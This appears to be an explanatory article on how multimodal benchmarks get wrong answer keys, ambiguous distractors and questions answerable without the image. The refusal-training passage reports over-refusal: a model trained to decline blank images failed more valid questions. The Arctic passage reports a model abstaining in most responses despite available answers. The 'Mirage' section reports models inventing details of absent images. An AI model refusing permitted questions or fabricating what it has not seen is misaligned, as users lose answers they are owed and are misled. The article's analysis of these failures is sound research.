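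How much an omission proves depends on the object. Let *π* be the share of similar pictures that contain the object, and *m* the probability that a caption mentions it when it is there. If captions never mention objects that are absent, the probability that an unmentioned object is present is

*P*(present | not mentioned) = *π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)].

The risk of treating an unmentioned object as absent can vary widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose 2% of bus stop photographs contain a suitcase and captions mention half of those suitcases. If a caption doesn't mention a suitcase, the probability that the photograph contains one is 1%, so "no" is a fairly safe key. Now suppose half of the photographs contain a litter bin and captions mention only one in ten of those bins. If a caption doesn't mention a bin, the probability that the photograph contains one is 47%, barely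 below the 50% before reading the caption, so "no" would be wrong almost half the time.

Whether there is a suitcase at a bus stop is easier to guess without seeing the image than whether there is a bin. Developers who want hard questions therefore push the language model to ask about common, inconspicuous things. Captions can easily leave these out, so their omission is the weakest evidence that they are absent from the image.

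The assumption is much safer when people have checked every picture for every item on a fixed list, as COCO's annotators did for 80 kinds of object. A widely used benchmark depends on their work.

### POPE and its corrected keys

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which tests whether multimodal models report objects that are not in an image. All its questions have the form "Is there a chair in the image?" For each of 500 COCO images, three questions ask about objects that annotators labelled, with the key "yes", and three ask about objects they did not label, with the key "no".

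POPE has three versions, which differ only in the "no" questions. The random version uses unlabelled objects chosen at random, the popular version uses the most common objects in the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The questions come from a template and the labels from people, so any errors in the answer key do not come from a language model.

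Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people examine all 500 images again and agree on an answer to each question:

| Key in POPE | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The "no" keys were wrong more often when the object was likely, as the formula predicts. The original annotators had missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Even so, the "yes" keys were worse. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The ambiguous cases included teddy bears, which only some annotators had labelled as bears.

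The error rate for "no" keys is low because annotators had looked for all 80 kinds of object in every image. Caption writers don't do that, so the low rate doesn't show that omissions from captions are harmless.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong keys, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of objects present that it reports. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, although its average F1 score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%. InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second as its score increased from 88.7% to 94.1%, and Ovis2-4B moved from third to first. Only 0.4 points had separated the top four models, so small changes in score could reorder them.

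The wrong "yes" keys had lowered the scores of models that answered "yes" less often. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" to 43.7% of the original questions, against 54.0% for InternVL2.5-26B. Under POPE's original keys, the larger model missed 254 objects, but on average only about 78 of those misses remained after the correction. The wrong keys had also hidden some real mistakes. On the random version, most models had almost twice as many false alarms under the corrected keys, because the original keys had counted mistakes such as taking a scooter for a motorcycle as correct answers.

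Wrong keys account for a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 yes/no questions have wrong keys, a model that reads 80% of the pictures correctly appears to make 230 errors, 40 of which come from wrong keys. A model that reads 98% correctly appears to make 68, 49 of which come from wrong keys. Something similar has happened with POPE. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for choosing where in an image a model should look, reports 234 answers that its system gave after a single view and that POPE's keys marked wrong. Under RePOPE's keys, 137 of them are correct. RePOPE excludes another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors.

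Qi and Wang found the same pattern in their newer questions. One of them examined 100 cases that a multimodal model had apparently failed, and found that 37 had a wrong stored answer and 18 were ambiguous. In a sample chosen without regard to the model's performance, the same author's answers differed from the stored ones 9.3% of the time. Either the author or the stored answer could be wrong, and the figure excludes questions the author couldn't answer.

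The results are harder to interpret when software, rather than people, labels the objects in the images. When Li, Du and colleagues used a segmentation program, SEEM, to list the objects in the COCO images, MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the adversarial version fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer distinctions between objects, which made the questions harder. Wrong answer keys would also lower the score, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

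### How errors add up

Each step in a pipeline can be fairly reliable and the finished benchmark can still contain many wrong keys. As an illustration, suppose that the description is right about the relevant fact 95% of the time, the question writer interprets it correctly 97% of the time, and the writer avoids adding a false guess 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of correct keys is

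0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.89.

About 530 answer keys would be wrong in a benchmark of 5,000 items. Later steps seldom correct these errors. When Zhang and colleagues converted open questions into multiple-choice ones, most of the errors came from the original answers.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a dark or crowded photograph can cause mistakes in captioning, detection and question writing. This overlap reduces the number of wrong keys. If every mistake by the writer fell on an item whose description was already wrong, 95% of the keys would be correct. If the errors never coincided, the figure would be 89%, almost the same as under independence. Occasionally two errors cancel out, for example when a detector misses the man behind the timetable but counts the woman twice.

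A more serious problem is that 95% may be too high for the details used in the questions. It is the accuracy for an average fact, but a writer looking for difficult questions chooses details that captioners and detectors also find difficult. If the description were right about only 85% of those details, the share of correct keys would fall to 80%.

Independence matters most when developers add a check. A check that catches 90% of wrong keys would reduce the error rate in the example from 10.6% to about 1%. But if half of the errors come from blind spots that the checker shares with the rest of the pipeline, it will miss all of those, and nearly 6% of the keys will still be wrong even if it catches 90% of the other errors.

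### Does it help if the question writer sees the image?

Current models can take the picture itself as input, which removes some sources of error. A model given the picture of the bus stop doesn't have to infer from a caption that there is no litter bin, or from two overlapping boxes that the woman is on the bench. It can also detect that a caption has the wrong colour for her raincoat.

A model that can see the image while writing questions can still get the answers wrong. The models that wrote the captions for Saito and colleagues and for Kim and colleagues could see the images and videos, yet they made errors, and a question writer can make the same ones. If it overlooks a person in the picture, its count will be wrong even without a faulty caption.

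A model that is given text as well as the image can still repeat errors in the text. For *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote captions and answers using both the images and transcriptions of the words in the images. When it couldn't resolve a doubtful transcription from the image, it repeated the error. One of its answers also mentioned two visible feet when only one was visible.

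Asking a model to recheck its own answers is a weak safeguard, because Saito and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that models are particularly poor at spotting their own errors. *CaptionQA* (2025) accepted a question automatically only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose the proposed answer when shown the image. People reviewed the rest and corrected or discarded the faulty ones, after which the questions were more accurate.

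Some faults in the answer key have little to do with how well the model that writes the questions recognizes what is in the image. It can recognize a dog and still guess wrongly who owns it. It can also recognize a teddy bear, but whether the key to "Is there a bear in the image?" should be "yes" depends on whether a toy counts as a bear.

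## How are near-miss wrong options made, and when is one of them also right?

An item with a correct answer key is still faulty if one of its distractors is also correct. Suppose the question about the bus stop photograph is "What is the dog doing?" and the key is "lying under the bench". The distractor "driving the bus" is clearly wrong, but too implausible to fool anyone. "Sleeping under the bench" is much more plausible, but it may also be correct, because a dog lying under a bench may well be asleep.

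The more a distractor resembles the correct answer, the harder it is to rule out, but the more likely it is to be correct too. Developers who want difficult questions therefore risk producing some with more than one correct answer. How often this happens depends a good deal on how they produce the distractors.

### Similar options and single changes

The simplest method is to give a model the question and the key and ask for similar options that are wrong. *Zooming without Zooming v2* (2026) does this, with the image included, to make training questions about details in images. The model must write three plausible but incorrect options that are relevant to the image, distinct from the key, and have the same grammatical form and about the same length as the key. But an option that is distinct from the key can also be right. "A folded umbrella" and "a black umbrella" match in form and length,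 and both are right because the woman at the bus stop is holding a folded black umbrella.

Other prompts specify what to change in the true answer. For the first-person videos in *Keep It in Mind* (2026), a language model changes a concrete detail, such as left or right, a number, an object's name or the order of events. Each wrong option has to contradict the true answer, so the prompt forbids paraphrases of that answer and anything that follows from it. If the true answer is "on the lower shelf in the kitchen", for example, "in the kitchen" can't be a wrong option.

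*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces CompHall, a benchmark in which each question has one near and one far distractor:

| Subject of the question | Near distractor | Far distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The opposite direction | A direction on another axis |
| Colour | The colour of another labelled object | An unrelated colour |
| Number | Off by one | Off by two |
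| Relation between two things | The same two with their roles swapped | An unrelated object from the scene |

A near distractor is sometimes less likely to also be correct than one that differs more from the right answer. Suppose a bench is to the left of a tree and lower in the picture. "To the right of the tree" is false, but "below the tree" would be a second correct answer. A program that writes such options has to check the vertical positions as well as the horizontal ones.

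When the answer is a number, a program can make all the wrong options by itself. The pictures in *CounterCount* (2026) show familiar things with an unusual number of parts. If a spider in one of them had ten legs, the options would include the true count (10), the usual count (8) and the number halfway between them (9). As long as the count recorded as the answer is correct, every other number is wrong.

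The risk that a distractor is also right is even lower for puzzles. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) uses a program to make each distractor by changing the correct solution so that it breaks exactly one rule, for example by letting a path through a maze cross a wall. Breaking a rule makes the solution wrong however closely it resembles the original, whereas no comparable rules determine whether a description of a photograph is correct.

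### Lists of typical mistakes

Another method is to give the model a list of mistakes that a test-taker might make. Fan and colleagues used seven for MuseBench, their test on artistic choices in films, games and other works. Suppose a film includes the bus stop, and the director cuts the street noise as the bus drives off without the woman. The question asks what effect this creates, and the key is "It makes the woman seem cut off from everyone around her." The seven kinds of mistake could lead to these invented distractors:

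| Mistake | Meaning | Invented distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical misread | A real technique with a wrong analysis | "The long take speeds the scene up and makes her seem panicked." |
| Over-simplification | Misses the main point | "The street goes quiet." |
| Concept swap | Confuses two related ideas | "It makes her seem to enjoy being alone." |
| Cause-effect inversion | Reverses cause and effect | "She feels so cut off that the street falls silent." |
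| Scope error | Applies a sound analysis to the wrong thing | "It makes the passengers seem cut off from one another." |
| Temporal confusion | Gets the timing wrong | "The silence before the bus arrives makes her seem cut off." |
| Partial truth | Gets one aspect right but misses the key insight | "It draws attention to her and makes her seem powerful." |

Fan and colleagues began to require a different mistake for each distractor after a model wrote four options that all expressed the same idea. Each option attributed the rhythm of a scene to the editing, described as the tempo, pacing, speed or frequency of cuts, so even an expert could not have chosen between them.

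Over-simplifications and partial truths can also be right, because they are meant to contain something true. "The street goes quiet" accurately describes the film, and is wrong only if the test-taker understands that they should choose the most complete answer.

The measured rate of this problem depends on what the checkers count. In a random sample of 400 finished questions, Fan and colleagues found only three (0.75%) with options that meant the same thing. In an overlapping study of 320 questions, two experts answered each question independently. A third settled their disagreements by rechecking the clip, and could also accept other options that the clip supported. This review changed the expected answer to 17 questions (5.3%), so counting equivalent options probably misses most of the disputable ones.

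Some MuseBench questions deliberately have two to four correct options, and the test-taker must select them all. This suits works of art, which often support several readings, but the two experts still disagreed about which options were correct. They chose the same answer to 86.9% of the questions with one correct option and the same set of answers to only 68.8% of those with more than one.

### Nearby objects and borrowed options

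Developers can also take wrong options from the scene. In *SSMNBench* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on people and objects seen by several cameras, researchers write the questions and answers, and fixed rules determine the wrong options. For a question about an object, the wrong options are the object closest to the correct one, the object that looks most like it and another random object from the scene. For a question about a body part, they are neighbouring or similar-looking parts.

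These wrong options are all objects in the picture, so a model can't eliminate them by checking which objects are present. But an object close to the right answer often has the same relation to the person. Suppose the question is "Which object is the woman at the bus stop touching?" and the intended answer is "the umbrella". She is also sitting on the bench beside the umbrella, so "the bench" is correct too.

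Body parts raise a similar problem, because the list Guo and colleagues use includes both hands and fingers, as well as the foot and its heel and toes. A person who touches a ball with a finger also touches it with a hand. Reviewers removed or changed questions they could not answer confidently from the relevant views, which should have caught many such cases.

Distractors can also be taken from other questions, which takes less work. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more to each from other questions in the same subject. These questions are text-only, but they show the risk of this method, because a language model chose the additions from a list and had to pick five even if none of them suited the question.

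GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions in both five-option and ten-option forms, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It answered 115 questions correctly only with five options, and on 102 of those it chose a borrowed option when given ten. Accuracy fell by 24.4 percentage points on questions flagged as negative, such as "Which of these is not...?", but by 5.9 points on the rest.

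An invented example shows why. "Salmon" is a wrong answer to "Which of these is a bird?" but becomes a right one if a program moves it to "Which of these is not a mammal?" The order of the options also changed, so the added options may not explain the whole drop. In two sets of human-checked judgements on 200 sampled questions, 47 and 31 questions had more than one correct answer, though 25 of the 31 remained unresolved. Bayram therefore presents the question set as a way to study this fault and advises against using its scores to rank models.

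### Wrong answers that models have given

Instead of predicting which options will tempt a model, developers can collect the mistakes that models actually make. Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *ZoomGain*, do this with details that are hard to see in a full image but clear in an enlarged part of it, such as the colour of a distant runner's shoes. Several models must agree on the answer when they see the enlarged part. The distractors then come from three places:

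- other things in the image, such as the neon-green shoes of another runner
- wrong guesses that models made without the image
- wrong answers that models gave when they saw only the full image

For the last group, three models answer each question ten times. Some of these "wrong" answers may be correct but worded differently, such as "crimson" where the key is "red", so the pipeline removes candidates that mean the same as the key or that also answer the question. Models then answer the complete item from the enlarged view. If they no longer choose the key reliably, the pipeline replaces or drops the distractors responsible. Two people selected the final 1,000 questions from a pool of 23,610 without editing any.

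The collected mistakes were good distractors. Only the 472 questions about attributes are multiple-choice, with four to six options each. When the 28 tested models answered these wrongly, they chose one of the collected mistakes 71.7% of the time, compared with the 54.5% expected if they had picked among the distractors at random. The more often a mistake had appeared in the 30 answers collected during construction, the more often other models chose it. Among 26 models that had no part in making the distractors, the share that chose a given mistake rose from 17.7% for mistakes that had appeared once or twice to 46.0% for those that had appeared more than ten times.

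Qwen3-VL-8B scored 15.9% on these questions in English, below the roughly 21.5% expected from random guessing. The distractors may have been very tempting, or some of them may have been right and the keys wrong. The check on the enlarged view makes the second explanation less likely. The effect of target size does too, because average accuracy across the whole benchmark rose from 28.9% for the smallest quarter of the targets to 55.2% for the largest, which suggests that models had trouble seeing the details.

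### When two options can both be true

A distractor *d* is safe if no image makes both *d* and the key *a* correct answers to the question *q*. For example, if a question asks the colour of one plain coat and the key "yellow" is right, then "green" must be wrong, and nobody needs to look at the photograph to know that.

Many pairs of options that look like alternatives can both be right. The simplest case is a pair of synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch". An editor will usually notice synonyms in everyday language, but only someone who knows the subject can tell whether two specialist terms mean the same thing.

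A distractor can also be right because it is a broader or narrower term than the key. If the key is "a dog", then "an animal" is correct too, and "a terrier" may be. Sometimes the terms overlap without either including the other. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark VMCBench by writing new distractors for existing questions. In one of its questions, about who is looking at a phone, the options are "man", "tourist", "child" and "nobody". A man can be a tourist, so the question has a single answer only if something in the picture shows that he isn't one.

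The boundaries between answer options can also be vague. SSMNBench includes questions about whether a joint is slightly bent, at a right angle or deeply bent. These categories are mutually exclusive in principle, but two careful people may disagree about which one fits an elbow bent at 95 degrees. They may also disagree about whether a raincoat is yellow or orange if its colour is between the two. Near-miss distractors make such disagreements more likely, because the most tempting alternative is usually the category next to the correct one.

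Finally, options can describe independent details, so more than one may be right. Another VMCBench question asks what a boy is doing, with the options "jumping", "smiling", "reading a book" and "waving". A boy can jump, smile and wave at once, so the item is sound only if the picture rules out all but one of the options. A question writer that sees the image can check this, but one that has only a caption may assume the boy isn't smiling because the caption doesn't mention a smile.

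Choosing the hardest distractors makes all these problems more common. Let *e* be the share of candidate distractors that are also correct. Suppose a model finds a share *t*₁ of these tempting, and a share *t*₀ of those that are really wrong. If the developer keeps only tempting candidates, the share of them that is correct is

*P*(correct | kept) = *e* *t*₁ / [*e* *t*₁ + (1 − *e*) *t*₀].

With invented values of 4% for *e*, 60% for *t*₁ and 20% for *t*₀, the result is 11%. Selection almost triples the share of correct options because they are more tempting than wrong ones. If the three distractors in each item are independent, the proportion of items with at least one correct distractor rises from about 12% to 30%. A test-taker who recognises two correct options and picks one at random loses the mark half the time. The benchmark therefore looks harder, but part of the added difficulty is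 unrelated to visual ability.

### AutoConverter

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues presented AutoConverter, a system designed to write distractors that are difficult but still wrong. It starts with an existing image, question and answer and keeps all three. GPT-4o, which can see the image, writes and checks the distractors in several roles:

1. Five "proposers" each suggest distractors based on one kind of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, reasoning badly, mishandling data or relying too much on the wording of the question. They give a reason for each suggestion.
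2. A "reviewer" comments on how tempting each suggestion is. The proposer then improves it, or removes it if it is too close to the correct answer.
3. A "selector" picks the three most difficult distractors from the pool.
4. A "checker" rates the item from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means that it is confident there is only one correct answer, and 1 means that the item is ambiguous or has several.
5. If the score is below 4, a "refiner" rewrites the distractors using the checker's comments. The checker then scores the item again, for up to three rounds.

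Basing wrong options on likely mistakes works well when each mistake leads to a definite wrong answer. One question asks for the radius of a circle with a triangle inside it. Two sides of the triangle are 8 and 15 inches long and the third is the circle's diameter, so the radius is 8.5 inches. AutoConverter offered 23, which comes from adding the two sides; 17, which is the diameter; and 9.5, which comes from halving 17 incorrectly. None of these can also be right, because the radius has only one value.

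Another question asks what a painting focuses on. The answer marked correct is Manifest Destiny, the belief that the United States was bound to expand across North America. One of AutoConverter's distractors is "focus on the sublime in nature", which Zhang and colleagues describe as visually correct. The question therefore depends on the marked answer being better than another that is also partly true. The people who wrote the original question used almost the same distractor, so human writers can make this mistake too.

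Zhang and colleagues removed each step in turn to find out what it contributed, and tested four small multimodal models on questions from MMMU. The correctness score in the table is the checker's average rating.

| Source of the distractors | Average accuracy of the four models | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-written options | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| GPT-4o with a one-sentence prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
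| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 42.7% | 4.64 |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 37.8% | 4.28 |

AutoConverter's questions were harder than those from the simple prompt and about as hard as the originals. The version without the refiner produced the hardest questions but also had the lowest correctness score. At least some of its extra difficulty probably came from questions with more than one correct answer. The refiner may also have made some valid distractors easier to rule out, so faulty questions may not account for the whole 2.9-point difference.

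The correctness score is weak evidence on its own because GPT-4o assigns it. The refiner also rewrites distractors until they reach a score of 4, so the average would rise even if the changes only suited GPT-4o's judgement. This may be why AutoConverter's distractors scored higher than the human-written ones.

A large human check provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues made VMCBench by applying AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 existing datasets. Six PhD students examined 2,400 of them: all 1,299 that scored below 5 and 1,101 chosen at random from those that scored 5.

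| Checker's score | Questions | Share that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

Questions that scored 5 were much more reliable than those that scored 1. But about half of the questions with the lowest scores were sound, so discarding them all would have removed many good ones. There were also many faulty questions among those that scored 5, because that group was so large. If 5% of its 8,151 questions were faulty, that is about 400, slightly more than the number of faulty questions in all the lower groups together.

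According to the students' verdicts, the original answer was wrong in 59% of the faulty questions, and AutoConverter had introduced the fault in the rest. The checker could not have caught the wrong original answers because it evaluates only the distractors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every original answer had been right, only about 2% of the top-scoring questions would have been faulty.

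They removed every question that the students had judged incorrect, which left 9,018. Nobody had checked about 7,050 of the questions that scored 5. If those have the same error rate, about 350 of them are faulty, or nearly 4% of the finished benchmark.

### Keeping only what the source contradicts

A stricter rule is to accept a distractor only if there is evidence against it. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 194 text-only questions about findings from Arctic research. A language model writes four to six candidate distractors by changing a number, a category, the direction of a change, or the scope or subject of a finding. In a separate step, a language model looks for a passage in the source paper that contradicts each candidate. It rejects a candidate if it finds no such passage, or if a reasonable reading of the paper could support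 the candidate.

The contradiction also has to hold under the conditions given in the question. A statement about sea ice may be false for one region in winter and true for another in summer, so the question has to specify the place and time. Otherwise, a distractor that is false under the study's conditions could still correctly answer the question as written.

The same rule would have prevented several of the faulty items about the bus stop. The question writer could keep "an open umbrella" as a distractor, because the caption says the umbrella is folded. "Rubber boots" and a count of two people would have to be dropped, because nothing in the caption contradicts them.

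Requiring every distractor to contradict the source limits the writer to details that the source addresses, and a short caption may leave too few distractors to complete an item. The rule also depends on the source being accurate. If a caption gives the wrong colour for a coat, the right colour contradicts the caption and passes the check as a distractor.

Wilcox and colleagues have not measured how well the rule works in practice. They say the remaining error rate is unknown, and no Arctic expert reviewed any of the questions. The scores of the models they tested don't show how well the rule works either. Each item included an option to abstain, and ChatGPT Astra chose it in 63.0% of its responses even when the expected answer was available. The questions could have been difficult, or the model could have had good reason to doubt the options.

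### How alike model-written distractors are

Distractors from different language models tend to resemble one another. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models from three families write new distractors for exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. The models received only the question, the correct answer and a request for good distractors. Zotos and colleagues then counted how many of the new distractors were identical to another model's or to the original human-written ones.

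The models often wrote the same wrong options as each other but seldom the same ones as people. Three models from the Qwen family overlapped the most, probably because they had learned from much the same data. Overlap between models was highest on the general science questions, perhaps because those have fewer reasonable wrong answers. The questions were factual and text-only, and a writer that sees an image has more material to choose from. Even so, a developer who combines wrong options from several models may get less variety than expected.

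Models also resemble one another when they answer questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared how people and language models spread their choices over the options in educational tests. The larger models were good at finding the correct answer but poor at predicting which wrong answers attracted people. Asking a model which distractors are most tempting is therefore an unreliable way to find the ones that would tempt people.

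Distractors taken from models' mistakes are designed to tempt models, so they can widen the gap between models' scores and people's even if every answer key is correct. This may not matter in a benchmark that only compares models with one another, and the shared mistakes that Shen and colleagues found are useful for such comparisons. It matters more when a developer compares models with people.

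## How can a question be answered without looking at the image?

When the text of an item is enough to find the correct answer, the clue may be in the question, the options, or a pattern across the whole benchmark. These invented items list the correct answer first.

| Giveaway | Question and options | How to find the key without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| The question states the answer | What is under the bench where the dog is lying? A dog; a suitcase; a newspaper; a puddle | Read the question |
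| Common sense | How many legs does the dog have? Four; three; two; five | Nearly all dogs have four |
| Implausible distractors | What animal is under the bench? A dog; a giraffe; a dolphin; a camel | Rule out the other three |
| A longer or more detailed key | Where is the dog? Lying on the ground under the bench, behind the woman's boots; on the road; by the tree; in a bag | Choose the longest option |
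| A key that shares most with the other options | What does the woman have with her? A yellow raincoat and a folded umbrella; a yellow raincoat and an open umbrella; a red raincoat and a folded umbrella; a yellow raincoat and a walking stick | Combine the most common details |
| A pattern across the test | How many people are at the bus stop? Two; one; three; four | Choose "two", the key to most of the counting questions |

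Near-miss distractors can reveal the key, as in the question about the raincoat and umbrella. Each distractor changes one detail of the key and keeps the other, so "yellow raincoat" appears in three options and "folded umbrella" in two, and only the key contains both. Replacing the walking stick option with "a red raincoat and an open umbrella" would remove the clue, because each detail would then appear twice.

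Patterns across a test are harder to spot, because each item looks sound when a reviewer reads it alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found several such patterns in benchmarks about space and distance. In VSI-Bench, which uses videos of indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench has questions that ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 that mention them.

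### Captions that could be told apart by their wording

Near-miss captions had this problem before language models began to write them. By 2023 several benchmarks gave a model an image and two captions with nearly the same words, and the model had to choose the true one. For example, one caption might describe a girl in white facing a man in black, and the other would swap the colours. Simple programs had made many of the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words in the true ones, with results such as "The grass is eating the horse."

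*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two programs that never received an image. One rated how plausible each caption was, the other rated how grammatical it was, and each chose the caption it rated higher. On 9 of 10 existing tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used type of model that matches images with text.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement in three steps:

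1. ChatGPT changed one element of a true caption from the COCO photo collection, with instructions to keep the new caption sensible and grammatical.
2. People compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were true. For example, changing "a man and a child" to "a man and a girl" makes no difference if the child is a girl.
3. A program balanced the remaining pairs so that neither rating would favour the true caption.

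For the last step, they calculated a gap for each pair of captions and each text-only model *M*:

*g* = *M*(true caption) − *M*(false caption).

They plotted each pair on a square by its two gaps, one for plausibility and one for grammar, and divided the square into a grid. They matched each cell with the one on the opposite side of the centre, where the gaps are about the same size but favour the other caption. They then discarded pairs at random from the fuller cell until both held the same number. If one cell had 300 pairs and its opposite had 120, they would keep 120 from each. After this, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption gives the right answer only about half the time.

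The finished set has 7,512 pairs. It leaves out false captions made by adding "no" or "not", because those words would reveal which caption is false. The balancing covers only the two measured clues, so another model might still detect false captions from other traces of ChatGPT's writing.

The older benchmarks had also made training on false captions like those in the tests look more effective than it was. This training had raised scores on those benchmarks, but Hsieh and colleagues found much smaller gains on SugarCrepe. The models may have learned to recognise odd captions as well as, or instead of, comparing captions with images.

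### Removing the image or the question

A blind test shows whether a model can use such clues. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), for example, runs a Polish benchmark without the images but with the same prompt and scoring rules. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. But if half the correct answers are "two", a model that always answers "two" scores 50%, so the most common answer is often a better baseline than chance.

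In theory, the importance of the image can be expressed as an amount of information. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, use the quantity

*I*(*a*; *v* | *q*) = *H*(*a* | *q*) − *H*(*a* | *q*, *v*),

where *H* is the uncertainty about the answer. Here *q* includes the options as well as the question. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, and the second is what remains after seeing the image too.

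Suppose a question has four options and the image settles the answer. If the options looked equally likely from the wording alone, the image supplies 2 bits of information. If the wording already made one option 90% likely and the other three equally unlikely, the image supplies only about 0.6 bits. Ahmed and colleagues prove that using the image can improve a model's performance on the standard training objective by at most this amount. Training on questions whose wording gives away the answer therefore rewards a model little for using the image.

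A choices-only test removes both the question and the image. If a model still scores well above chance, the correct options may stand out, for example by their length, but the model may also have inferred the questions. Given "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice", it could guess that the question asks for the capital of France and choose Paris. This would be a fault in a visual benchmark, because the item doesn't depend on the image, but not necessarily in a text-only geography test, because the model had to know the answer. Making the options the same length would not fix the visual item.

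*Jako Tako or Fluent?* also includes a test that removes the question but keeps the image. Success on this test is even less of a concern. Anyone who sees the bus stop photograph and the options "a folded umbrella", "an open umbrella", "a walking stick" and "a rolled newspaper" can choose the one object in the picture without reading the question, but they still need the image.

Comparing the blind and choices-only scores can help a developer find the fault. If a model scores 60% without the image and 58% from the options alone, the question adds little, so the developer can start by checking the options. If the choices-only score is 25%, the clue is in the question or in how it relates to the options.

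Judging whether a single question needs its image is much harder. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from which the developers had already removed those that language models could answer blind. On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models together were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Most of these ties would be expected even if the blind answers had no connection to the questions. Degtiarev and colleagues estimated that such answers would produce ties on 17.0% of the questions, which leaves an excess of only about 48 questions as possible evidence that images weren't needed.

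### Answering as if the image were there

The prompt can affect the result of a blind test. Many models describe images that nobody has given them. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour a mirage and examine how it affects benchmark scores. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro for the number on a licence plate without attaching a picture, it replied "BYR 3342" and said the plate was from Texas.

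In one experiment, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without the images. In "mirage mode", the prompt still included an instruction to base the answer on the image. In "guess mode", the prompt also included a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to take a best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it was lower in guess mode for 23 of the 30 subjects, higher for five and equal for two.

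| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 in mirage mode | GPT-5.1 with the images |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% | 76.0% |

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image, and becomes more conservative when told to guess. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because it covers one model and the instruction to guess also asked for a reason. But it does show that if developers tell a model it is guessing when they filter questions, they may keep some that the same model would answer correctly without the image under an ordinary prompt.

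A model can also answer from memory. It may have seen public test questions during training, and can then answer them without the image even if their wording gives no clue to the answer. When Asadi and colleagues added the benchmark's name to the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both benchmarks they tried.

Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. This figure includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes/no questions, and on such a test a model that scores 80% with images would keep 63% of that score by guessing at random.

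The opposite problem arises with models that refuse to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was blank or unrelated to the question. Training cut the share of blank images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated as supporting the question from 73.9% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of questions about valid images that the model failed to answer from 2.6% to 14.8%. Declining when the image is blank or unrelated is better for users. However, such a model would score close to zero on a blind test even if every question stated its own answer, so a low blind score is evidence of sound questions only if the model attempts to answer them.

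### How many models must answer correctly?

Developers often run several models without the image and remove items according to how many answer correctly. The outcome depends heavily on the rule, because some correct answers will be lucky. If *n* models guess independently among *k* options,

*P*(all are correct) = (1/*k*)ⁿ

*P*(at least one is correct) = 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ.

If three models guess at random among four options, the probability that all three are right is 1.6%, and the probability that at least one is right is 58%. In practice, models tend to favour the same options, which makes it more likely that all three are right and less likely that at least one is.

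Li and colleagues used the strict rule for SEED-Bench. Their three-model filter, described earlier, removed 5.52% of the questions, more than lucky guesses alone would explain. If the three models knew some answers and guessed the rest independently, they would have known the answers to about 4% of the questions.

That estimate is probably too low, because a model can detect a clue and still answer incorrectly. If each model had a 70% chance of correctly answering one kind of giveaway question, all three would do so only 34% of the time, and about two-thirds of those questions would remain in the benchmark.

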